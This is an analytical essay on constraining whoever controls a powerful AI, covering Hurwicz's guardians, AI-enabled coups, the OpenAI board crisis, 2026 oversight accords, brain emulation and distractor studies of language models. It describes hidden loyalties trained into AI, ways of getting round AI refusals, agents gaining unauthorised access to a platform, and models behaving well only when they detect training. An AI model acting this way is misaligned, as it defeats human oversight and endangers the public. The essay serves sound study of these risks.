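These results support situation design, because the individual seems to matter less where other people can obstruct her. They also support careful selection, because a controller who escaped the checks on her would be much like an autocrat without parties or a legislature.

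The result for democracies is less clear. The method only detects differences between one leader and the next, so if democracies tend to replace a leader with someone similar, a death will leave growth unchanged even if nothing restrains either leader. Selection, rather than checks, could therefore explain part of the result. The sample of 22 deaths could also have been too small to detect a moderate effect. When Jones and Olken used other ratings of which countries were democratic, one of their two tests found some effect of democratic leaders.

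Jones and Olken add that checks can also restrain good leaders. Democratic institutions might have prevented Machel's disastrous policies, but they might also have held back Deng Xiaoping's successful ones in China. The planners should probably accept delays to good policies in order to guard against a permanent tyranny, since the delayed benefits can usually be recovered.

They also could not easily avoid this drawback by finding another leader like Deng. Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth in *Leader Value Added* and found that few were statistically significant. If economists can seldom tell who was good for growth after seeing the results, examiners are unlikely to do better beforehand.

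### Who guards the guardians

The pressures that worked on Milgram's subjects can also work on auditors, judges and board members. If every such guardian needs another, the chain never ends. Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for work on designing rules for self-interested people, discussed this old problem in his prize lecture.

Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, explains why well-designed rules are not enough. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. Hurwicz rejects the claim that such an arrangement enforces itself, because the claim assumes that people make only the moves the rules allow. People can also lie, take bribes or ignore the rules, and he calls the game that includes these options the "true game". Enforcement succeeds when illegal moves are less attractive than legal ones.

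He then describes several ways to end the chain of guardians. In one, three guards form a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. Each guard has a reason to stay honest as long as the others would report him, and no fourth guard is needed.

Hurwicz says the circle works if watching is enough to make people behave honestly, which is a large assumption. A guard must be able to notice wrongdoing and act on it, and he must prefer doing so to taking a share of the treasure. If all three guards agree to split the treasure, nobody outside the circle will stop them. Hurwicz observes that a normally law-abiding person may be worse off obeying the law when everyone else is breaking it. So both honesty and shared corruption can be stable, and the circle does not determine which one the guards settle into.

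Elections can let people outside a corrupt group hold it accountable. In Hurwicz's example, both the inspectors and their supervisors are corrupt, but the supervisors are elected. Because voters can remove them, the supervisors have a selfish reason to discipline the inspectors. Hurwicz also describes officials who exposed a bribery ring partly to advance their careers. Neither solution requires unusually honest people, but the first requires free elections and voters who find out what happened, and the second requires someone other than the wrongdoers to reward the officials.

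The controller of a powerful AI would strain all of these arrangements, as a simple calculation about bribery shows. Suppose an official cares only about her own interests. She will refuse a bribe if p × L is greater than B, where p is the chance that someone catches and punishes her, L is what she would then lose, and B is the size of the bribe. If she has a one in five chance of losing a career worth $2 million, she will take any bribe above $400,000. A controller could raise B by offering more money, lower p by using the AI to hide the payment, and lower L by protecting the official from punishment.

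Hurwicz's other answer is that some people will refuse the bribe, however large. He calls them "intervenors" if they also have the power or standing to influence other guardians. He thinks they may be rare but do exist, and that well-functioning societies try to choose judges and rulers from among them. His account of institutions therefore allows for selecting people of good character, although he denies that enforcement always depends on them. This gives the planners a reason to vet the guardians as carefully as the controller.

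He also mentions barriers that need no guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit. A computer that needs two separate keys to run certain programs is a similar barrier. People still have to build and maintain it, but they can do much of that work before anyone has a reason to corrupt them.

### When a ruler no longer needs people

Past rulers also needed many people to carry out their orders. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Citizens got in their way, many soldiers were slow to act, and 190 lawmakers reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later, it credited the citizens' resistance and the soldiers' passivity.

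Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that powerful AI could remove this safeguard by replacing the people who might refuse. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that openly obey no one else. Someone at an AI company could train hidden loyalties into systems that appear to serve everyone, and those systems might pass the loyalties on to systems they help build. A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan a coup, break into computer networks or design weapons, running as many copies as its computers could support.

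The paper proposes safeguards for each of these dangers:

- Developers and governments should train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even when the request comes from the head of the company or the government.
- Outside experts should inspect systems for hidden loyalties, and strong computer security should make it hard for one person to alter them secretly.
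- Several groups, including other branches of government, should have access to advanced AI, and armed forces should buy it from more than one supplier.
- Companies should disclose what their systems can do and how they use them internally, so that a few insiders cannot build up an advantage unnoticed.

An AI that refuses to help with a coup would do what the reluctant soldiers did in Seoul. Anthropic makes the same comparison in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company notes that people seizing power have needed many others to cooperate, and it wants Claude to refuse to be one of those helpers, even if Anthropic itself asks.

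The comparison is imperfect because soldiers differ from one another more than copies of an AI do. A commander might persuade most of a regiment and still meet refusals, but a trick that fools one copy will probably fool the rest. Anyone who can retrain the model can also change every copy at once. These are good reasons to use several suppliers, and to require the consent of people who answer to different bodies before anyone changes how the systems respond to dangerous orders.

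A controller might also get round the refusals by dividing a plan into innocent-looking tasks, or by convincing the AI that her opponents are the ones staging a coup. Developers cannot yet rely on AI systems to stay within limits. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that in July 2026 many AI agents gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

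An AI that can refuse its controller may also refuse a lawful order in a real emergency, or be wrong about which government is legitimate. Having it refuse only a few extreme acts, such as closing a parliament by force, would make such mistakes rarer, but would not prevent slower ways of taking power. Letting an AI refuse to help requires less trust in it than letting it act on its own judgment, because refusal leaves the decision with people.

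### What strict controls do to decent people

Economists have found that treating everyone as one of Hume's knaves can make some people behave worse.

In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Kosfeld and Falk (2006) paired students as an agent and a principal. The agent started with 120 points and decided how many to give up, and the principal received twice that number. Before the agent decided, the principal could set a minimum or leave the choice to the agent. A selfish agent would give nothing if left free and exactly the minimum otherwise, so a principal paired with one would always receive more points by setting a minimum.

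Most agents gave less when the principal set a minimum. With a minimum of 10 points, agents gave an average of 17.5, compared with 23 when the principal left them free. Those who gave less generally said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. A minimum of 20 points recovered most of the loss, because it forced the least generous agents to give more.

These costs may be smaller than the experiment suggests. In *Hidden Costs of Control* (2012), Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the versions with lower minimums and found mostly small costs, which largely conflicted with the original results. It also seems to matter who imposes the limit. In another version of the original experiment, agents gave more when the researchers set the minimum than when their own principal did. This is another reason to write limits into the post before anyone knows who will hold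 it.

In December 2001, Boston's fire commissioner replaced unlimited sick leave with a limit of 15 days and cut the pay of firefighters who exceeded it. Ten times as many firefighters called in sick over Christmas and New Year's Day as the year before. The economist Samuel Bowles, who describes the case in *The Moral Economy* (2016), thinks such penalties can make people feel free to neglect a duty as long as they pay for it. He argues that incentives can also strengthen good motives if people understand and accept their purpose, and cites Ireland's tax on plastic bags, which shoppers largely accepted after a public campaign.

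In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit suggests combining the two approaches by starting with screens and adding sanctions afterwards. Screens determine who can hold an office or what an office-holder can do. Pettit thinks most officials do their duty without calculating what they could gain by neglecting it, and that constant threats encourage them to start calculating. He therefore recommends starting with sanctions that a decent official would not resent, such as her colleagues' good or bad opinion, and using severe ones only for people who do not respond.

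Pettit's approach suits ordinary public offices better than control of a powerful AI. Escalating sanctions work only if the first offence is survivable and somebody can still punish the second. If a controller could make her position permanent with one decision, the planners would need to rely mainly on screens, both vetting her carefully and removing the most dangerous options, for example by making it technically impossible for her to retrain the AI alone.

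Crowding out is still a reason to choose checks carefully. Kosfeld and Falk's agents gave only a few points less when controlled. A loss that size is worth accepting to prevent a permanent seizure of power, but may not be to prevent padded expenses. Requiring two keys for an irreversible order would hardly bother a conscientious controller, but requiring approval for every email might make her resent the whole system.

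### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

The nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI was meant to constrain the company's chief executive, and its duty was to humanity instead of to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of its directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman but little other power. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire him and any employees who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman. Within five days Altman was back as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had removed him had agreed to leave the board.

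The episode shows that a formal power to dismiss someone works only if other people go along with it. The directors never explained their reasons in any detail, so employees had little basis for siding with them. Many employees were also about to sell shares at a price that depended on the company's survival. The episode does not show that Altman was unfit for the post. A law firm that later investigated concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that his conduct had not required his removal.

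The staff, who might have refused to help a bad controller, put this one back in office. A board in this position would do better if it could publish evidence quickly and held something the company needed, such as one of the keys to its most capable AI. Powerful AI could leave staff with less influence. If OpenAI had needed few employees, their threat to resign would have mattered little, and whoever could give the AI orders would probably have won.

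### The commitments of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One of its proposals was to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Amodei committed Anthropic to doing so whatever other companies did. Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment.

An evaluator who works inside a company can notice things that never reach a written report, such as staff who are afraid to raise a problem. But working every day among the people she is judging may also lead her to identify with their project, as Haslam and Reicher think Milgram's subjects did. Rotating the evaluators would help with this, but it would not stop the company from ending their access. A company can withdraw access it promised voluntarily unless a contract or law prevents it.

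On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, each company agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls that monitor its models, a team that checks whether the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

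The agreement is one page long and has no legal force. Mondaq notes that it contains no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance, and doesn't specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. Trump called it "morally binding". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, his administration was considering whether to turn it into binding regulation.

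Much of the follow-up in the next two months was scheduling. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that companies and officials set dates at a meeting on 3 December, more than two months after the signing. The companies still had to hire an outside auditor, and they were to do so by 31 December. By then they were also to form their internal teams and announce how they would put their controls in place. Minimum internal standards were due by 31 January 2027, and the companies said they would "aim" for their board committees to meet by the same day.

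In Fortune, Avani Desai (2026) raises the same regress by asking who audits the AI auditors. She has an interest in the answer, since she is CEO of Schellman, a firm that sells such assessments. Financial auditing faced the same problem after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned tens of millions of dollars a year from Enron and approved misleading accounts. Congress responded by creating a public board with the power to inspect and punish auditing firms. The Accord creates nothing comparable for AI.

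A board committee at Meta may give Mark Zuckerberg useful advice and warnings, but it can't restrain him for long if he is determined to ignore it. He holds a majority of shareholder votes through a special class of shares, so he can replace directors who oppose him.

The government has some powers that do not depend on the companies' consent. Baker Botts reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several leading AI companies and will probably compel executives to testify and hand over documents. A new Super Intelligence Force is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies and, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. But investigations and lawsuits are slow and usually begin after the harm has occurred.

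They also provide little protection if the controller is the president. The administration that would enforce the law against a company would then itself need to be restrained, by courts, Congress, voters and officials willing to refuse orders. That is why *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends giving other branches access to advanced AI before any one branch can dominate the rest.

### What could bind an unwilling controller

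The planners have to assume that the controller may one day want to escape the checks on her. Nobody has yet tried any of these checks on someone with sole control of a very powerful AI, so the following assessments are inferences from the cases above.

| Check | What gives it force | Would it hold a controller who resisted? |
|---|---|---|
| The Accord's auditor and board committee | The company's own promise | No, though they might alert others |
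| Embedded evaluators | The company's own promise | No, unless a law or contract guarantees their access |
| A board that can dismiss her | Company law | Only if staff, investors and whoever runs the computers obey the board |
| Federal investigation | Legal power to compel evidence and impose penalties | Probably in a company, if it acts in time; much less likely in the White House |
| AI systems that refuse to help seize power | Their training, and security against tampering | Possibly, if she cannot retrain or replace them |
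| Keys held by separate bodies | Physical control of computers | Probably, until she can take the keys or build another system |

Auditors and evaluators can still be very valuable alongside stronger checks. Someone who holds a second key needs to know when to withhold it, and an evaluator inside the company may be the first to notice a reason to do so. But a warning is of little use if it reaches only people the controller can dismiss.

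All the stronger checks must be in place before the controller can block them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar see an opportunity because nobody knows who will eventually control the most powerful AI. A chief executive might win control, but so might a rival or a president, which gives her a selfish reason to accept strict limits on everyone. That reason weakens as one person pulls ahead.

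## Whether situationism weakens the case for brain emulation

An emulated controller would need checks on her power too. Supporters of brain emulation hope that she would need them less than other controllers, because she would be a copy of someone whom people already know to be decent. A situationist can object as follows:

1. Supporters expect emulation to be safe because it preserves a particular person with a record of decency.
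2. What a faithful copy preserves is that person's dispositions, which produced decent conduct in ordinary human situations.
3. An emulated controller would be in a situation no human has been in. She might think very fast, exist in several copies and be able to edit her own mind. She would also be cut off from ordinary company and have enormous power.
4. Dispositions that lead to good conduct in one kind of situation are a poor guide to conduct in a very different kind.
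5. The original's record is therefore weak evidence about how the emulation would behave.

This argument is compatible with some people having stable characters. Christian Miller, who thinks most people have stable but mixed traits, could accept every step. To reject step 4, a supporter of brain emulation would have to believe that the person emulated has a virtue that persists in almost any situation, and that somebody could have recognised it beforehand.

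Choosing someone with a good record is better than drawing lots, even if the record loses most of its value as evidence when that person becomes an emulation. In the earlier illustration, choosing the top scorer lowered the risk of harm even when the test's validity was only 0.1.

### How strange the situation would be

Some of the differences in step 3 may be smaller than they sound. One cost estimate puts early emulations at up to about five times human speed, for $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. At that speed, an emulation would find conversation with ordinary people tedious, but it would not live anything close to a century over a weekend. Supporters accept that a copy running 10,000 times faster than everything around it could go insane. It would experience a one-minute wait for a reply as about a week.

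Copying would create problems that no person has faced. Two copies of a controller would start with the same memories and then have different experiences, and each could claim the post. Roger Dearnaley (2023), in *3. Uploading*, proposes that all copies of a person, and the original if she is still alive, share a single vote. His rule would stop a controller from outvoting others by copying herself, but it would not settle which copy gives the AI its orders.

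Editing may be more dangerous. An emulation could remove a fear that distressed it and so lose something that had kept it honest. It would then judge the result with its altered mind and might see nothing wrong.

An emulation's values could also drift without any editing. In 2025 a supporter of emulation proposed training AI systems to imitate particular people until the systems amounted to emulations. One critic answered that people's values change over ten years, so a fast copy would soon diverge from its original. The supporter replied that people usually approve of how their values have changed. The critic thought this was close to a tautology, since people judge the change by the values they ended up with. The planners have more reason to worry about drift than the original does, because they chose her for the values she had at the time.

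Whoever runs the computer could make the emulation's situation much less strange by keeping it at human speed, forbidding copies and edits, and letting it spend time with people who knew the original. But they would still have power over the emulation, and the restrictions would remove much of the reason for wanting one, since many supporters hope it would think faster than people and improve itself in time to deal with a dangerous AI.

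### Why power might make a faithful copy worse

The argument from unfamiliar situations is not enough by itself to predict bad conduct, because if the original's record is weak evidence of how the emulation will behave, the emulation might turn out better or worse than the original. Several writers on AI safety give reasons to expect it to turn out worse.

In essays from 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why revolutionaries who sincerely want to help people so often abuse power once they have it. He gave an evolutionary explanation: among early humans, someone who honestly believed he would lead better than the current chief could gain followers more easily than a liar. If he then used his position to benefit himself and his relatives, he would leave more descendants. Evolution would therefore favour people who are idealistic before they gain power and selfish afterwards, even though they never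 planned to deceive anyone.

Yudkowsky concluded that people run on "corrupted hardware" and should be suspicious of some of their own conclusions. If a person concludes that everyone would benefit if he broke the rules to seize power, he should keep to the rules anyway, because people reach that conclusion far more often than it is true.

If Yudkowsky is right, even an honest interview with the original person would not reveal the tendency, because she would not know she had it. A faithful emulation would inherit it. Yudkowsky thought a well-designed AI would have no such tendency unless somebody put it there. His explanation is plausible but hard to test. The laboratory studies of power fit it, but they fit equally well with ordinary temptation, which needs no special evolutionary history.

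Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, made a broader argument in 2018. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on, and he saw no reason to expect human values to be different. Even a helpful AI might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up, and their value judgments would become more or less random. It might also offer them irresistible new pleasures, or moral arguments that were persuasive but wrong. He calls such weaknesses human safety problems, and thinks AI designers should not start by assuming humans are safe.

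In 2025, Dai compared emulation with his preferred plan, which is to pause AI development until people understand much better how to settle philosophical questions, and then build an AI that is very good at philosophy. He considered copying carefully selected people somewhat acceptable but "a lot scarier". His reasons included that power corrupts and that a person who thought long enough about what to value might end up selfish.

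Dearnaley thinks that people who see emulation as a safe route confuse having human desires, as Stalin did, with caring about other people's desires. He points out that people invented locks and police because they couldn't count on each other to care. He thinks even a very moral person with superhuman abilities might become an autocrat who interferes in every detail of other people's lives. He considers emulation more dangerous than designed AI, and believes that only an AI with no selfish desires could control powerful emulations.

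He sets a very high standard. An emulation could fall far short of selflessness and still be a tolerable controller. Many presidents have been tolerable without being selfless, though most of them had courts and rivals to limit them.

### Emulating many people

The supporter who proposed training AI systems to imitate people accepts that some emulations would be dangerous, and so suggests emulating a fairly large group, more than ten people once the technology is well tested and eventually perhaps everyone. If a few turned out to be violent or cruel, the others would band together and enforce norms, as people do now. The first groups would need careful selection, partly for skill in philosophy, and laws would have to protect emulations from abuse.

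Making this reply means conceding a good deal to situationism. The plan now relies on the group around a good person, which is a form of situation design, rather than on her remaining good after copying. It may be a better plan for that reason, but its safety then depends on how well the group can restrain its members.

Mutual restraint works best among people of roughly equal power. Dearnaley expects emulations to compete in upgrading their own intelligence, and thinks the winner could dominate the losers as thoroughly as everyone else. If he is right, the group would have to control upgrades from the first day, while its members are still equals. Another critic worries about people who secretly run emulations on private servers and mistreat them. Emulations would find it harder to rebel against a tyrant than human populations do, because someone else can switch off the computers they run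 on.

Situationism raises another difficulty, because people in the same surroundings may go wrong together. Suppose each of ten emulated people has a one in five chance of becoming willing to abuse power, and the group can restrain abusers unless they are a majority. If the risks are independent, the chance that six or more become willing to abuse power is about 0.6 percent.

Now suppose most of the risk comes from the surroundings. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that life as an emulation makes 80 percent of people go bad, and that otherwise about 13 percent do. Each person's overall risk is still one in five, but the chance of a bad majority rises to nearly 10 percent.

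The more conduct depends on the situation, the less protection a large group of emulations gives if they all share the same surroundings. Ten copies of one person would give even less, since they would also share her weaknesses. Varying the surroundings as well as the people would help. For example, different organisations could run the emulations in different ways.

Dai asked why the first group would emulate anyone else once it had gained power. The supporter could not guarantee that it would, but said that as one of the first, they would try to add many others in the second group instead of ruling alone. This may well be sincere, but sincere predictions about one's own behavior can be wrong. People told Milgram that they would stop at about 150 volts, yet most participants in his original experiment went further.

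Dai also expects many people to object to a first group chosen for skill in philosophy, because its members' views would be unrepresentative. Atheists, for example, would probably be heavily overrepresented.

A company that used only faithful emulations might also lose to a rival that built minds that were less human, with a far larger working memory or an instinctive grasp of advanced mathematics. The supporter suggests that laws could ban reckless changes, or that the early emulations would find a solution. But this competitive pressure is part of the emulations' situation, and it might lead a decent emulation to alter itself in ways it would once have refused, to stop a more dangerous competitor from winning.

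### When the copy is partly a designed AI

The numbered argument assumes a faithful copy. The proposal to train AI systems by imitation shows how difficult it may be to obtain one. A program would record what a person does in many circumstances and learn to predict her next action. The hope is that the program would come to work as she does, and so act as she would in new circumstances.

A program can predict someone well without working the way she does, and it may then behave quite differently from her when conditions change. To reduce this risk, the supporter suggests also giving the program recordings of her brain activity, which make her actions much easier to predict. The recordings would get older as training went on, so that the program could not just read off a choice she had already made. The supporter would train the program from scratch instead of adapting a large existing model,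 so that it would not begin with abilities far beyond hers.

One opponent of emulation research sees a similar problem in copies made by scanning. Scientists who cannot work out how neurons change over hours and days may use machine learning to approximate those changes. The copy could behave just like the original for half a minute and then slowly turn into something else. If it controlled a powerful AI, the controller would combine a person's dispositions, untested in their new surroundings, with learned components that might fail outside their training.

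This opponent mainly objects that the research would do harm long before it succeeded. Scientists would understand parts of the brain before they could copy a whole one, and AI companies could use that knowledge to build more powerful designed AI. Another researcher agrees about projects that aim at complete emulation but makes an exception for some brain mapping, because it might reveal how the brain produces compassion and help people design kinder AI.

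The opponent expects a complete human emulation to be very powerful, disconnected from humanity, and possibly corrupted by power. But they would probably still accept that danger, because they think designed AI is so likely to kill everyone. So someone can take the situationist argument seriously and still prefer a complete emulation to a designed AI.

### Whether a designed AI depends less on its situation

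Supporters compare emulation with designed AI, so the argument from unfamiliar situations counts against their proposal only if a designed AI's behavior depends less on its situation than an emulation's does. Language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and are the basis of today's chatbots, provide some evidence about this.

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) took the idea for *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* from the experiments that situationists cite. They collected 60 "moral distractors" (30 short texts and 30 images), a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. A pleasant text might describe a picnic and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They left out extreme events such as a death in the family, which might reasonably excuse someone from their usual duties.

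The researchers put the distractors before questions from three standard tests. In MoralChoice, which has 687 clear cases and 680 ambiguous ones, the model chooses between two actions, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. In the other two tests, the model judges other people. One uses 500 everyday situations from a collection called Norm Bank, and the other uses 250 real disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

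For MoralChoice, the score is the probability the model gives to the action that follows a moral rule, divided by the total probability it gives to both actions. A model that gives 0.6 to helping and 0.2 to driving on would score 0.75.

The researchers tested three small open models (Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B) and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was given only the texts. The table gives the largest average effects of the unpleasant texts on any model, and the results for GPT-4.1.

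| Test | Compared with no added text | Compared with neutral text | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoralChoice, clear cases | Score over 30% lower (Llama) | Score just over 10% lower | Significantly lower score |
| Norm Bank | "It's wrong" over 20% more likely (Qwen) | Over 15% more likely (Qwen) | No significant effect |
| Reddit disputes | Verdict that everyone behaved badly 7.1% more likely (Gemma) | 4.45% more likely (Gemma) | No significant effect |

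The drop of over 30 percent occurred in only one model, and any added text lowered that model's score, even pleasant text. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from putting extra text before the question, whatever the text's mood. Comparing unpleasant text with neutral text better measures how much the unpleasantness mattered. Images had much smaller effects, at most about 1.6 percent.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant details did not reliably help, and it made two of the small models more sensitive to them. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced the effect but did not remove it. In one case, Qwen considered whether living with a messy roommate had put the user in a bad mood, and treated this as relevant to a later moral choice.

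Shaw and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned what people are likely to do after a bad experience, and that stories about bad experiences often excuse bad behaviour. If so, Yudkowsky's contrast between people and AI is less reassuring than it seemed in 2008. Although an AI that learns from human writing has no ancestors who profited from power, it has read about many rulers who did, and it could learn to imitate them without anyone intending it.

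The study has limits as evidence about a powerful AI. The models answered written questions and had nothing to gain, GPT-4.1 is well behind the leading systems of late 2026, and larger models in the same family were not consistently steadier than smaller ones. A distractor is a small, irrelevant change to a familiar task, whereas sudden control over a country would be a large and highly relevant change. How well a model ignores distractors such as foul smells may therefore not predict how it would behave with power.

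Other research they review bears more directly on whether the character trained into a model carries over to new situations. Several studies found gaps between the values models state and the values their choices imply, a problem much like the one Milgram found in people. Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) reported patterns inside a language model that tend to activate in situations people associate with particular emotions. Patterns related to desperation may push models towards unethical actions. If this also happens in more powerful systems, a model that is kind in ordinary conversation could act differently when it is about to fail at an important task.

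The conduct of both emulations and designed AIs depends on their situation, so situationism does not favour designed AI over emulation. But it removes much of one advantage that supporters claim for emulation, which is that people can trust the copy because they trusted the original.

The two might still fail in different ways. The main reason to prefer an emulation, raised in the debate over Davidson's comparison of takeovers, is that even a cruel human ruler would probably want some people to survive. Situationism barely affects this reason, since even the people who behaved worst in the classic experiments showed no sign of wanting everyone dead.

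Designed AI has an advantage over brain emulation because developers choose what it learns. They can train it to behave well in many situations where it could gain by abusing power, but they can't choose the upbringing of an adult whose brain they copy. This training helps little if the AI learns to behave well only when it recognises a training exercise.

The argument from unfamiliar situations also matters more for some uses of an emulation than for others. An emulation that checked other AI systems' work at human speed, with colleagues to consult and no authority to act alone, would be in a situation fairly similar to an office job, so the planners could learn a lot about how it would behave from the original person's record. The argument is much stronger against giving an emulation sole control of a powerful AI.

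## Whether situationism strengthens the case for brain emulation

The evidence that makes an emulation hard to predict in strange surroundings also suggests a way to keep it well behaved. People are fairly consistent within one kind of situation, as Hartshorne and May found and Doris accepts. Nobody can keep a living controller in one kind of situation, because she gets tired, makes enemies and remembers every compromise. Whoever runs an emulation can come much closer. A situationist could therefore argue as follows:

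1. People's conduct depends heavily on their situation.
2. The operator of an emulation can set its whole situation, including how rested it is and what it remembers.
3. By trying many situations on copies of the same mind, the operator can find those in which it behaves well.
4. The operator can then use it only in situations of that kind.
5. Nobody can do this with a biological person, so an emulation is easier to keep good.

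The original person would not need to be unusually virtuous. Someone who is honest when she is rested, unhurried and among colleagues would be good enough, as long as the real decisions arise in situations like those in which the operator tested her.

### Shulman's saved states

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described most of the methods this would take. His main subject was economic competition between emulations. He expected it to favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. For example, an employer could store a worker's mind at its most alert, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought the same techniques could produce emulations with motives that people could trust:

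1. The operator stores a saved state, a copy of the emulation at one moment. Every copy started from it begins with the same motives and loyalties.
2. The operator puts some copies through "exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations, and direct observation of their emulation software".
3. If they pass, further copies from the same saved state go to work for a short time.
4. Before experience can change a copy's values much, the operator deletes it and starts a fresh one.

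The last step deals with drift and any slow change that years in office would cause, but not with temptation. The leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' experiment became much more selfish when a more lucrative option appeared, and a fresh copy would face such an option too.

Shulman thought some people would accept deletion because of their views on personal identity. He cited a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought she dies. Someone who thinks she would survive the machine might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion the way a soldier accepts the risk of death.

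That willingness is also dangerous. In Shulman's example, a country could destroy its enemy with a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's inhabitants. Ordinary people would consider those deaths a disaster, but a superorganism could replace the lost members from saved states, so fear of retaliation would restrain it much less.

Shulman also explains how groups that distrust each other could use copies to enforce a treaty. Suppose two governments, each made up of copies of a different person, want to ban a dangerous technology, but neither wants to let the other's inspectors see its secrets. They could form inspection teams with copies from both sides. The teams would run inside a program that protected them from tampering and whose code anyone could read. Every member could raise the alarm independently, but only in short, public messages that left no room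 for hidden information. Regularly resetting the inspectors would stop them from taking secrets home. This partly answers the question of who guards the guardians, because rivals have less reason than colleagues to cover for each other.

One saved state, copied billions of times, could also staff an army, a civil service and a police force, and provide a copy to watch every resident. Shulman writes that this could enforce a liberal democratic constitution, but warns that it could also create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". A force copied entirely from one loyal saved state would have no soldiers like those who were slow to obey President Yoon. Shulman also recommended choosing early emulations carefully for their character, rather than relying on the methods alone.

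### What constant resets would cost

The economist Robin Hanson, who has written at length about a future economy of emulations, was not convinced. In *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), he pointed out that successful species and organisations share values closely on a small scale, as in a team or firm, and much less on a large one. He took this as a sign that shared values are hard to maintain. A large mind may not keep its values in one place where someone can check them, and finding and removing every difference between copies might not be worth the effort.

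Hanson also thought that short-lived copies would innovate less. Copies that work at different jobs for a long time learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they learned into one mind. A single version that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Because evolution and culture have long adapted people to loyal teamwork, increasing loyalty further would probably weaken some other trait, such as mental agility.

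Hanson argued that most of the benefits are available more easily through property rights, contracts and trade. An emulation could agree to the terms of a copy's life, including when it would end, before being copied. A commenter on Hanson's post added that shared values do not guarantee cooperation. If a thousand copies each put their own survival first, they have the same values but strong reasons to fight each other.

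Hanson's criticism counts mainly against Shulman's prediction that superorganisms would outcompete everyone else. Planners who want a safe controller could accept slower and less inventive copies, at least until a rival began using copies that kept learning. Hanson's preferred remedy, law and contract, is a form of situation design.

Losing memory is a bigger problem for a controller than for most workers, because her decisions build on each other. She could leave notes for her successor, but if each copy works for an hour before being reset, and each hour's notes take two minutes to read, after 30 hours reading will take up the entire hour. Through the notes, a copy could also pass on a change in its values or a persuasive argument against being reset.

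Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) suggests ways round this for both emulations and designed AI. An institution could reset most workers often and let a few keep their memories, while others with less background supervise those few and block anything catastrophic. For a major decision, it could start several fresh copies, brief each one differently, and let them discuss it or vote. Voting removes errors that vary at random between copies, but not those that come from their shared surroundings.

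Resets also discard whatever a controller has learned about right and wrong. Forethought thinks that such methods could allow an institution to pursue its founders' values for millions of years, and that this would be an existential risk if the values were poorly chosen. Someone using this method in 1800 might have preserved a decent, thoughtful person who saw nothing wrong with slavery.

### A room for careful thought

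In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) proposed using an emulated person to define an AI's goal. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure for working out what to value, instead of a list of values. Christiano's procedure begins with a mathematical model of one person's brain and a description of an environment with powerful resources, where the person can think for as long as she needs. Her final conclusions define the AI's goal. The AI may not have to run the model, since it may be able to work out roughly what she would conclude.

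This proposal applies situation design to a single mind. The designer can leave out most of what made people behave badly in the classic experiments, such as time pressure and an insistent experimenter. Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, the proposal was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

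One objection is that a person might become very strange after centuries of thought in an artificial environment, in ways that nobody outside could predict. The designers can take precautions but cannot guarantee that these will work. The proposal also assumes that an AI should judge actions by their consequences. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* suggests that people may make this assumption because this kind of ethics is the easiest to teach a computer.

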